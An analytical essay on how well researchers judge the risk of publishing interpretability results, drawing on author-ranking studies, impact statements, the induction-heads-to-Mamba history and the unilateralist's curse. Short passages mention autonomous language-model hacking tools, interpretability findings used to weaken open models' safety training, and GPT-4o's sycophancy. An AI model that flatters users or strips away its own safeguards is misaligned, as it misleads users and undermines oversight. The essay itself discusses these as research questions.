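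On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave authors' highest-ranked papers an average score of 4.80 and their lowest-ranked papers 4.50. The difference is small but far too consistent to be chance. About 38% of the highest-ranked papers were accepted, compared with 26% of the lowest-ranked. Authors also had a reasonable idea of how unreliable their rankings were. On average, they estimated a 37% chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42% of them. They were still slightly overconfident, but this estimate was much closer than 70% was to 25.8%.

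The rankings were accurate enough to improve the reviewers' scores. Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The method that Su and colleagues tested changes the scores as little as possible to fit the author's order, so it gives the second and third papers 5.5 each. To test this, they picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by about a fifth.

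Citations can be used to test authors' rankings without relying on reviewers. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the ranked papers for 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors. Among accepted papers, the author's ranking separated the well-cited from the rest better than the reviewers' scores did. Authors may promote their favourites, which would make the rankings partly self-fulfilling. The result held when Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but these adjustments don't cover promotion in talks and conversation.

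Co-authors often disagree about their joint work, however. Rastogi and colleagues also collected rankings at NeurIPS, and when two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they put them in opposite orders 32% of the time. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about as often, at 34%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may reflect taste, because quality has no agreed definition. But co-authors know the work about equally well, so the three members of the imaginary team should not expect to agree about its risk either. The lead author's estimate is therefore a poor substitute for asking all three.

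### Why a ranking can be right when every rating is too high

Authors who overrate all their papers can still rank them usefully if they overrate each one by the same amount. In the earlier notation, if two papers have the same b, the difference between their estimates depends only on V* and random error.

If risk judgements work in the same way, asking an author which of her results most needs a second opinion may be more informative than asking whether a particular result is safe. She could not use the ranking alone to decide whether to publish, because that depends on whether V* is above zero, which a ranking doesn't show. The rankings would also become unreliable if b grew with the credit a paper brings. The table uses invented numbers for three results by one author and leaves out random error.

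| Result | V* | Estimate if b is +3 for every result | Estimate if b is +1, +1 and +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more circuit of a known type | +1 | +4 | +2 |
| A better probe | +2 | +5 | +3 |
| A general mechanism that suggests a cheaper design | −2 | +1 | +4 |

With a constant bias, the author wrongly believes all three results are worth publishing, but she still identifies the general mechanism as the most doubtful. If the bias grows with the credit, the mechanism looks like the best of the three. The NeurIPS and ICML experiments cannot show which case is more realistic, because they concerned quality, and an author has no obvious reason to overrate one of her papers relative to the others when the ranking has no consequences.

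The citation results suggest that authors may be able to tell which of their papers will be influential, and therefore where a mistake would matter most. Influence increases both the benefit and the harm of a result, so this would help them estimate the size of V* but not its sign. It could still help a laboratory decide which results to examine closely. Su and colleagues recommend similarly modest uses for quality rankings, such as deciding which papers need an extra reviewer, and leave acceptance decisions to people.

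Authors may rank their papers less honestly when the rankings have consequences. In the ICML survey, 59% thought they would probably give the same ranking if the conference used it in decisions. Su and colleagues mention a professor who might rank a student's paper too high to help the student find a job. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rejoinder*, their reply to commentators, that an author might rank a borderline paper above one that is certain to be accepted, to help the borderline one get in. Similarly, an author who knew that her riskiest result would be delayed could nominate the one she cared about least. In 2026, ICML used scores adjusted by authors' rankings in its decisions. Su and colleagues were running an experiment there and expected to report on it later that year, which may show how authors rank when their rankings affect decisions.

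Only 24% of authors at ICML in 2023 had more than one submission, so most could not rank their submissions against each other. The doctoral student, too, may have only one result. Two of the commentators, Bengio and Zhang, suggested that authors could compare a new paper with their earlier ones, which would give her at least some comparison if she has published before.

### What authors write about harm

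In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

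Ashurst and colleagues also counted words and found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". They call these counts a crude proxy, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, even if none of the counted words appear.

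*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 such statements. Some described only benefits, and others described benefits at length and harms briefly. Some discussed technical consequences, such as making a system more robust, without explaining what these would mean for society. Others said the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on how people applied the work. An interpretability researcher could truthfully say the same of almost any general mechanism, but a team has to decide whether to publish before it knows the applications.

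None of this proves that authors underestimate harm. If most accepted papers do more good than harm, accurate statements will lean towards the good. Authors may also have been in a hurry. In a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which both analyses cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement. Or they may have known about a harm and left it out for fear of rejection. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds, and Nanayakkara and colleagues think this left the statement's role unclear. The statements therefore show what authors were willing to publish about harm, which may differ from what they believed.

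Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy consumption in detail. This analysis was the main contribution of some of the paper's authors, and most university teams have nobody to do such work.

### Recognising a danger without reducing it

Researchers who build a tool for attacking computers cannot easily overlook its potential for harm. The 2026 revision of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 54 papers about systems that use language models to break into computers with little or no human help. Security researchers build these systems to test defences. The review examines whether the papers' authors acknowledged dual use, meaning that criminals could use the same system, and whether they reported doing anything about it.

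| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | 31 of 54 | 57% |
| A concrete countermeasure | 8 of 54 | 15% |
| A concrete countermeasure, among papers that acknowledged dual use | 7 of 31 | 23% |
| A concrete or generic countermeasure, among papers that acknowledged dual use | 16 of 31 | 52% |

Of the 54 papers, 57% acknowledged dual use and 15%, or eight papers, included a concrete countermeasure. Seven of those eight also acknowledged dual use, so the share of papers acknowledging dual use that included a concrete countermeasure is 23%, not 15%. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the authors restricted access to the system for security reasons, reported a newly discovered weakness to whoever could fix it, or gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. They counted general advice about securing computers as generic.

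Authors were much more careful about safety in their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as isolating the system from other machines or having a person approve its actions. These precautions prevent accidents during the experiment, but they offer no protection once someone else has a copy. In half of the papers, the authors released either their code or the prompts used to direct the attacks. Authors reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons in only four papers.

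Happe and Cito judged only what the papers reported. Some authors may have withheld their code as a precaution without saying so. The share of papers with countermeasures rises to 70% if it includes those that gave only generic advice and all those without a public release. Some authors may also have rightly concluded that a countermeasure was unnecessary, since almost all of the systems used attacks that defenders already knew about. The gap between acknowledging a danger and reducing it is real, but its size depends on how one interprets papers that don't mention countermeasures.

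Interpretability authors have a harder task, because their results are not designed to do harm. Since 43% of attack-tool authors did not mention misuse, a paper that explains a mechanism inside a language model could easily omit it too. Even authors who mention a risk may change nothing else. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a third conference, ICLR, where authors who resubmitted papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns usually left the research itself unchanged.

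If the imaginary team wrote "this result could help developers build more powerful models", the paper would be more honest, but the risk would not be lower. The sentence might even point developers to the remark about the cheaper design. The team's risk judgement only matters if it affects what they release, to whom, or when.

### Declaring that a release needs no safeguards

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as a language model or a dataset scraped from the internet. Authors judge this risk themselves, and those who think their release doesn't pose it can answer "N/A" without addressing safeguards.

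The conference puts some pressure on authors to answer carefully. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper about fusion reactors, reproduces the checklist instructions. Under these instructions, reviewers see the answers and take them into account, the final version of the answers appears with the paper, and a paper without a checklist faces rejection without review. But answering "No" or "N/A" is not generally a reason for rejection, and "N/A" can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Without a clear justification, a reader cannot tell whether the authors considered a risk and dismissed it or never considered it.

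*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), a paper close to interpretability, answered "N/A" when asked whether it discussed both the positive and negative effects of the work on society. Its authors explained that they had discussed benefits, including a less resource-intensive way for practitioners to understand how they have set up a model's training, but not harms or misuse, because the method "is itself a tool for furthering understanding of neural networks". They also noted, under a question on research ethics, that the paper involved no high-risk release of a model or dataset.

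They may well be right, because their experiments used artificial data and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which seem hard to misuse. This is also only one paper, found by searching for such answers, so it is not evidence of how common they are. The justification is still weak, because it would apply equally to a harmless paper and to the imaginary team's. They see a more efficient way to understand training as a benefit, but Hobbhahn and Chan would recognise it as a possible route to faster model development.

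The question about safeguards covers only data and models, so it misses the kind of risk that matters most for interpretability. With *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, for example, Zhang and Wang (2026) released code and a large set of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a model's activity into features. The question covers files like these. It doesn't cover the imaginary team's remark about a cheaper design, which is a sentence in a paper, so the team could truthfully answer "N/A" and still publish the riskiest thing it knows.

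Authors submit the checklist with the finished paper. By then, judging by Tetlock's experiments, having to justify their answers probably won't make those answers less biased. A team that answered the same questions at the start of a project and again before submission could at least compare its earlier and later opinions.

### The missing answer key

None of these studies compares an author's risk judgement with a known correct answer. For quality, researchers could use review decisions, review scores and citations as imperfect substitutes. For risk, the correct answer would be V*, and finding it would require knowing what happened because of a publication and what would have happened without it. The studies of impact statements and attack tools therefore measure how often authors mention harm or act on it, which doesn't show whether they judged the risk accurately.

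Researchers could test part of the judgement by asking authors for checkable forecasts. Before releasing a result, an author could estimate the probability that, within two years, a paper on a more capable architecture will cite it as a motivation, or that a company will report using it to make a model cheaper to run. After two years, researchers could score these forecasts as they did the forecasts of NeurIPS acceptance. The scores would show whether authors systematically underestimate how much developers use their work, though not whether releasing it did more good than harm. Until someone collects such forecasts, the closest substitute is the later history of results whose release people disputed at the time.

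## What happened after disputed interpretability results were published

An interpretability researcher could improve her risk judgement the way a weather forecaster does, but only if she could find out how her earlier judgements turned out. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can check whether she is well calibrated, meaning that her percentages match how often it rains. If it rained on half the days she gave a 30% chance, those forecasts were too low and she can raise future ones.

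### What calibration needs

People become well calibrated by making many clear predictions and seeing whether they come true, but publication decisions offer few chances to do this. An author who decides that a result is "probably fine" has not said what would prove her wrong. The effects may take years to appear, and by then many other people will have contributed to them.

Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much Gwern, an independent writer who did not seem to be trying to make AI more powerful, had affected AI capabilities. One thought his effect was substantial because deep learning researchers named him as an influence. Another doubted that he accounted for 1%, or probably even 0.1%, of the variation in capabilities. The first replied that almost no individual accounts for that much. An author would have the same difficulty working out what her own paper led to.

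An author would also have too few cases to judge the risk from her own record. Suppose that 2% of foundational results do serious harm. If she publishes five, she has a 90% chance of causing no serious harm (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), so she would learn almost nothing from a clean record. To rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence, she would need about 150 harmless results and would have to know the outcome of each.

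Even a long record can mislead if a few results account for most of the impact. If 99 results are worth +1 each and the hundredth is worth −200, publishing all of them does net harm, but an author who looks back after the first 99 sees only successes. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that the benefits are just as uneven, since one breakthrough could greatly improve people's ability to understand models. An author who withholds everything because most papers achieve little might withhold that breakthrough.

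Researchers could pool their records to get more cases, but someone would still have to trace what each result led to. Anthropic's 2022 induction-heads paper is unusual because later researchers wrote down what they took from it.

### How induction heads became a test for new designs

Transformers rely on attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size. They needed much less computation on long inputs but were worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

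Fu and colleagues used two small tasks closely related to what induction heads do. In the first, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model reads pairs of letters and numbers, then has to give the number paired with the final letter. After reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, it should answer "2". According to Fu and colleagues, the Anthropic team had argued that the ability to solve tasks like these explains most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

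Fu and colleagues found that existing state space models did badly on these tasks, and designed H3 to pass them. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, another can store information for the whole text, and multiplications between them make comparisons possible. In the example above, the first part detects that an "a" has just appeared, which allows the "2" to enter long-term memory. When "a" appears again, the final multiplication outputs the "2".

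| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The task scores come from tiny two-layer models, and the perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). H3 nearly matched the Transformer without using attention, and a version with two attention layers beat the Transformer.

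Fu and colleagues borrowed a test from the induction head research that needed little compute, and used it to find what their models lacked. H3 did not copy the induction head itself, which works through attention. The parts they used to fix the problem came from earlier work on state space models and on more efficient forms of attention. The finding therefore both motivated a design and served as a tool for faster development, two of the routes to capabilities that Hobbhahn and Chan describe.

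The test had limits, however. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but was worse at predicting real text. The borrowed idea made a large difference to models without attention, but with two attention layers each, H3 was only slightly better than Gated State Spaces, at 19.6 against 19.8.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised the H3 design in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They compared candidates on recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which they made harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. When a text doubles in length, the compute needed by H3 or Hyena only slightly more than doubles. Hyena's core operation was twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at about 64,000. A model with that advantage could process whole textbooks with a reasonable amount of compute, but their language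 tests of Hyena used only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### What became of H3 and Hyena

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) replaced H3 as a leading design within a year. It simplified H3's structure and made what the model keeps or discards depend on the content of each token. Gu and Dao explained the need for this with two tasks, one of which was again the induction-heads task. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes the code that made H3 run quickly on graphics chips as a direct ancestor of the code behind later models.

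By 2026, some very large models used Mamba layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a language model from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 550 billion parameters, which combines Mamba layers with attention and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. NVIDIA reports that it generates text up to about six times as fast as comparable open models, with similar accuracy, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, with three layers that need less computation for each layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). NVIDIA ran these comparisons itself and used different software for its own model, so they do not isolate the effect of the Mamba layers.

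Hyena was later used to model DNA, which its designers' language experiments did not suggest. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which mixes three kinds of Hyena layer with a few attention layers. At 40 billion parameters, it trained between 1.2 and 2.9 times as fast as an optimised Transformer. It is the basis of Evo 2, a model that processes DNA. In a comparison of smaller models on DNA, the best mixture of Hyena layers reached a perplexity of 2.83, compared with 3.09 for attention alone. An author in 2022 listing the likely uses of a finding about language models would probably not have included genomics.

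In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless still call Transformers the industry standard, though they write that layers like Mamba's have entered the mainstream through large hybrids. Transformers remain standard, Ku and colleagues explain, because the cheaper layers save money mainly on very long texts, where they also fall furthest behind attention in quality. Designers therefore combine the two. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes recent frontier models that add either a few full-attention layers or layers that attend only to nearby text.

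MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tried a hybrid and abandoned it. The hybrid's low-compute layers came from another line of work, so this is evidence about the general idea rather than about H3. Sun, who led the initial training of MiniMax's M2 model, recounts in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company's earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. Sun went back to full attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) confirms that the company found no variant that used less compute and reliably matched full attention. VentureBeat has since reported that the next model, M3, will use sparse attention, which reduces computation by making fewer comparisons.

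### Whether publishing the finding did harm

People disagreed about this long before the larger models existed. James Payor, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thought that researchers were publishing too much, and cited Anthropic's series on Transformer circuits, which includes the induction-heads paper, as an example, although he admired the work. He thought the net effect could plausibly be terrible, with little upside, but acknowledged that not much had happened yet in either direction. He reasoned that interpretability gives people some slack by helping them understand their networks better, and that capabilities researchers use it up by building larger and more complicated ones. Another commenter replied that the papers had an obvious benefit because they drew many researchers into work that helps alignment.

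Others who defended publication argued in 2023 that architectural ideas inspired by interpretability did not last as models grew. They drew on the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs built on human insight. Potts rejects the assumption that ideas from interpretability must be elaborate and specialised. His example is how Transformers represent word order. Researchers studied how the original method failed on longer texts and replaced it with one that scaled better, which helped make today's long inputs possible.

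*Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows that the strong form of the 2023 argument, that nothing of this kind lasts, no longer holds. A weaker form has more support. Ku and colleagues had their own design to promote but still wrote that "remarkably few proposals" had brought consistent gains at scale, and MiniMax's experience shows that a design can pass every small test and then fail.

But the survival of an idea does not prove that publishing it did harm. Whether it did depends partly on how much later these models would have appeared without the induction-heads paper. State space models already existed in 2021, and Fu and colleagues credit the associative-recall task to a different source. The compute-saving layers in Qwen3.5 belong to a family that Lahoti and colleagues trace to a 2021 paper, a year before Anthropic's. Companies would therefore probably have built large hybrids anyway, perhaps somewhat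 later or with worse layers. Whether publication did harm also depends on whether it is bad for the world that models can process long inputs with less compute, and people who have the same technical facts can disagree about that.

The induction-heads paper probably sped up work on efficient architectures, since two teams said it shaped what they built. The speedup could have been a few months or much less, and nobody has estimated it. Later interpretability researchers also built on the paper, and that benefit is just as hard to measure. More than four years after publication, the sign of V* is still uncertain, even in a case where the teams that used the paper credited it.

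If the Anthropic team had made a forecast of the kind proposed earlier, estimating the chance that a paper on a more capable architecture would cite their work within two years, H3 would have resolved that forecast before the end of 2022. The window would have closed long before *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so the team would have learned from the result about the papers but not about the largest models.

### Later uses of interpretability to improve models

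*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses interpretability more directly, to choose which parts of a model to keep. The researchers started with a small Llama model with 512 attention heads, each of which makes its own comparisons between tokens. They removed the heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at retrieving information. They then kept the 20 most important heads and replaced the other 492 with state space components, which need less computation. To check the result, they removed the new model's components one at a time and found that 11 of the 20 heads were critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 replacements.

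A reader might do something very similar with the imaginary team's paper and its code for locating the mechanism. Sun had considered a similar approach for M2, in which engineers would identify the important heads and keep full attention in them, but he thought it nearly impossible to find them all. A result from a billion-parameter model doesn't show that he was wrong about larger models.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) traced retrieval heads during training in models that combine full attention with layers limited to a window of nearby text. With a large window, the retrieval heads began to learn much later, apparently because the windowed layers had already absorbed most of the training signal. This result gives designers a reason to try smaller windows, even though larger ones might seem safer.

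After MiniMax tried to convert a partly trained model to windowed attention, the model's performance fell as texts grew longer. Sun's team concluded that induction heads and retrieval heads form early in training and that later training can hardly change them. Both concepts came from published interpretability research, and they helped explain the failure but did not produce a better design.

Potts lists older examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. Research on register tokens, extra inputs that give a vision model somewhere to store information, improved vision Transformers. Potts also credits long study of attention with several fundamental improvements, but he counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, and a narrower definition would shorten the list.

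There has been misuse as well: people have drawn on published interpretability findings to weaken the safety training of openly available models.

We know about these cases because researchers and companies chose to describe their methods. The public wouldn't know if a company used an interpretability finding in a secret model, so there may be more uses than the known ones.

### Two readings of a thin record

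This list is still short compared with the amount of published interpretability research. One explanation is that interpretability is mostly harmless. Stephen Casper told Hobbhahn and Chan that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, and that a lot of mechanistic work may have little relevance for engineers of any kind. If so, such cases should remain rare as the field grows.

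The other explanation is that interpretability has been too weak to have much effect. Another researcher they consulted defined success as understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He thought alignment probably required that level of understanding. But he also expected such understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because engineers had found current architectures largely by guesswork and had probably left a lot of room for improvement.

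On this view, harm scales with usefulness. Let u be how much a result helps people understand models, s the benefit to safety per unit of u, and c the harm from added capabilities per unit of u. Then

V* = s × u − c × u = (s − c) × u

When u is close to zero, V* is close to zero whatever s and c are, so we can't tell from years of harmless papers whether s or c is larger. Better tools increase how much good or harm a publication can do, but they make a good publication bad only if the balance between s and c changes.

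The balance might change if understanding helps designers only after it passes a certain level. Suppose the benefit is 4u and the harm is u², where u is the level of understanding. A result with a u of 1 is then worth +3, and one with a u of 6 is worth −12. These numbers are invented, but an author who believes in this kind of curve should publish early results freely and become more careful as the field succeeds. As an extreme case, one commenter asked the others whether they would publish a tool that explained an entire network in plain language. A defender of publication was unsure, because the main benefit of publishing is to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would leave little of that research to do.

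Interpretability also has few known successes in safety. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story to point to. He cited the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine its internal mechanisms. But Anthropic's use of steering to study whether a Claude model recognises tests is a better result for safety.

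Potts's account fits the second explanation better than the first, but it also allows a more worrying one. He describes many cases in which interpretability improved models and none in which it clearly made them safer. If that difference is real, c may already be larger than s for some kinds of work. But the difference may only reflect what is easy to measure, since a benchmark shows an improvement within days and there is no comparable way to measure a disaster that didn't happen.

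The engineering uses from 2025 and 2026 make the first explanation somewhat less likely than it was in 2023. But most of them are small, and all the architectural ones concern how models retrieve information from long texts, so they provide little evidence about the risk of publishing, for example, a probe for deception.

### The case that newcomers worry too much

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that newcomers worry "way too much" about the possible harm of their work. He often met newcomers without mentors who were very stressed about this. He agreed with Hobbhahn and Chan that a newcomer's first project carries little risk, and thought these newcomers would do better to focus on learning. He was in effect claiming that b is often negative for people at the start of their careers.

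The known cases support Nanda. Hobbhahn and Chan could name only two architecture papers that had drawn on interpretability, and both used the same result from an experienced team at a well-funded company. A student who finds one more circuit in a small model is in a very different position. Nanda has an interest in the answer, though, because he wants a large and thriving field, and he was giving his impression of newcomers he had met, not survey results. People who worry a lot may also be more likely to ask him for advice.

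He suggested that established researchers still consider the problem by asking whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or producing a fundamental insight that others build on, were too hard to predict and too paralysing to worry about. A commenter drew a similar distinction in physics, arguing that a scientist with a specific reason to think fission could produce a bomb should hold back, but that withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve almost nothing.

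For the imaginary team, this advice would mean deleting the remark about the cheaper design and publishing the mechanism. That is less cautious than starting with a private document, and the induction-heads case gives some reason to hesitate. Nanda cites induction heads as an example of a direct effect, but Fu and colleagues drew a test from the paper. An author asking Nanda's question in 2022 could easily have missed that use.

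An anxious author is also less likely than a careless one to learn from experience that she misjudged the risk. An author who publishes a harmful result may eventually hear about the harm, but one who withholds a harmless result sees nothing happen, just as she would if her caution had prevented a disaster. She gets useful feedback only when another team publishes the same result. If she wrote down what she feared and when she expected it to happen, she can then compare her prediction with what developers do.

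## How the unilateralist's curse works and when it applies to publication

A team can withhold its paper and still see the finding published next month if another team has the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the model behind the curse, in which people who can each act alone release too much, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

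"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but there were still almost none in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, however many other landowners would have thought it a bad idea.

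### The model

Suppose N people can each release a result, and each wants to release it only if that would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of V* is V* plus a random error d, as in the earlier equation but without the bias b. Anyone whose estimate is above zero releases the result.

A person releases a harmful result when d is larger than −V*. If V* is −1, for example, any error above +1 makes the result look worth publishing. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One person then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them releases the result is therefore

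P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. About 84.1% of such errors are below +1, so one person wrongly releases a result with a V* of −1 in 15.9% of cases. With four people the probability is 1 − 0.841⁴, or 49.9%, and with five it is 57.8%. (The paper says that the probability passes 50% at four people, but strictly that takes a fifth.)

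P depends on how large V* is compared with the typical error. If V* is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, at least one of five people still releases the result 57.8% of the time, but each release does twice as much harm. Armstrong (2016) made a similar point about rare disasters in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to the paper. People have little data on rare disasters and must rely on theoretical models, so their views differ widely and the curse gets worse. The same is probably true of interpretability.

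If the standard deviation stays at 1, the probability that at least one of five people releases a result is 10.9% when V* is −2 and 0.7% when V* is −3. Multiplying the harm by its probability gives an expected loss of 0.58 at −1, 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3. The curse therefore does most damage through moderately harmful results, which a sensible person could easily misjudge. This conclusion assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If researchers sometimes misjudge a result completely, the worst results will be released more often than calculated here.

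As N grows, P approaches 1, unless the result is so harmful that nobody could ever make a big enough mistake about it. A working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a short proof, which is that F(−V*) is below 1, so F(−V*)ᴺ approaches zero. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) describes the case of one scientist in 100 who pursues research that everyone should leave alone. If each of 100 scientists has a 99% chance of judging such research correctly, the probability that at least one goes ahead is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

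The same group is very unlikely to withhold a good result. If V* is +1, the result stays private only if all five people have errors below −1, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A single author would wrongly withhold it 15.9% of the time. Having more people who can publish therefore means that fewer good results are withheld through excessive caution, but more bad ones are released.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

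Bidders at an auction have a similar problem. Suppose several oil companies, each with its own survey, bid for the right to drill in a field worth about the same to all of them. If the surveys are right on average, the company with the highest estimate has probably overestimated the field's value, and it is also the most likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues think the two curses have the same structure, except that bidders want a purchase that is good for themselves, while the people in the model want a release that is good for everyone.

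With five people and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.16 above V*. If V* is −1, the most optimistic person's estimate averages about +0.16, and that person publishes more often than not. That person need not be reckless or unusually foolish. On another result, with different random errors, someone else would be the most optimistic.

Other ways of combining the same opinions give much better results. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that a majority of a group is more likely to be right than any one member if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. The advantage grows with the size of the group. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this theorem. They note that as a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to V* while its highest estimate gets further above it.

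If the five people in the example decided by their average estimate, which has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, they would wrongly publish a result with a V* of −1 only 1.3% of the time. If they decided by their highest estimate, they would do so 57.8% of the time. Together they know enough to decide correctly in almost every case, but they often go wrong because each of them can publish without the others.

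### Adding a bias towards publishing

This calculation assumes that everyone cares only about the common good and is as likely to underestimate a result as to overestimate it. So choosing more conscientious researchers would not remove the curse, unless they also made smaller errors or stopped acting on their own estimates alone. In an endnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that an optimistic bias would make wrongful release more likely, but call this "unrelated to the curse". The bias is a separate cause, but together with the curse it makes wrongful release more likely than either would alone.

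Suppose career incentives set b to +0.5 for every author. An author then publishes a result with a V* of −1 if −1 + 0.5 + d is above zero, so the error d has to exceed only +0.5 instead of +1.

| People able to publish | Probability of release without bias | Probability of release if everyone has a bias of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 77.1% |
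| 5 | 57.8% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The bias adds 15 percentage points to the risk of release from a single author and 26 to the risk from a group of five. Without random error, the bias would have no effect here, because every author would estimate the value at −0.5 and decide against release. Training that removed the bias from all five authors would still leave a 57.8% chance of release. Letting only one of the five decide would reduce the chance to 30.9%, even if that author remained just as biased.

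A bias towards caution has the opposite effect, and the curse can then be useful. Suppose V* is +1 and anxious authors have a b of −1.5. One such author would withhold this good result 69% of the time, but five would all withhold it only 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the curse can offset a pessimistic bias in this way, although they suspect such situations are rare. If Nanda is right about how much newcomers worry, they may be less rare in interpretability.

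### When the model applies

**Several people can release the result.** They include people who could work it out as well as those who already know it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine The Progressive pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept decisions away from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. Likewise, if the imaginary team publishes its mechanism but leaves out the remark about a cheaper design, any competent reader may work out the remark. This partial release, though meant as caution, could then increase the number of people able to release the idea from three to several hundred.

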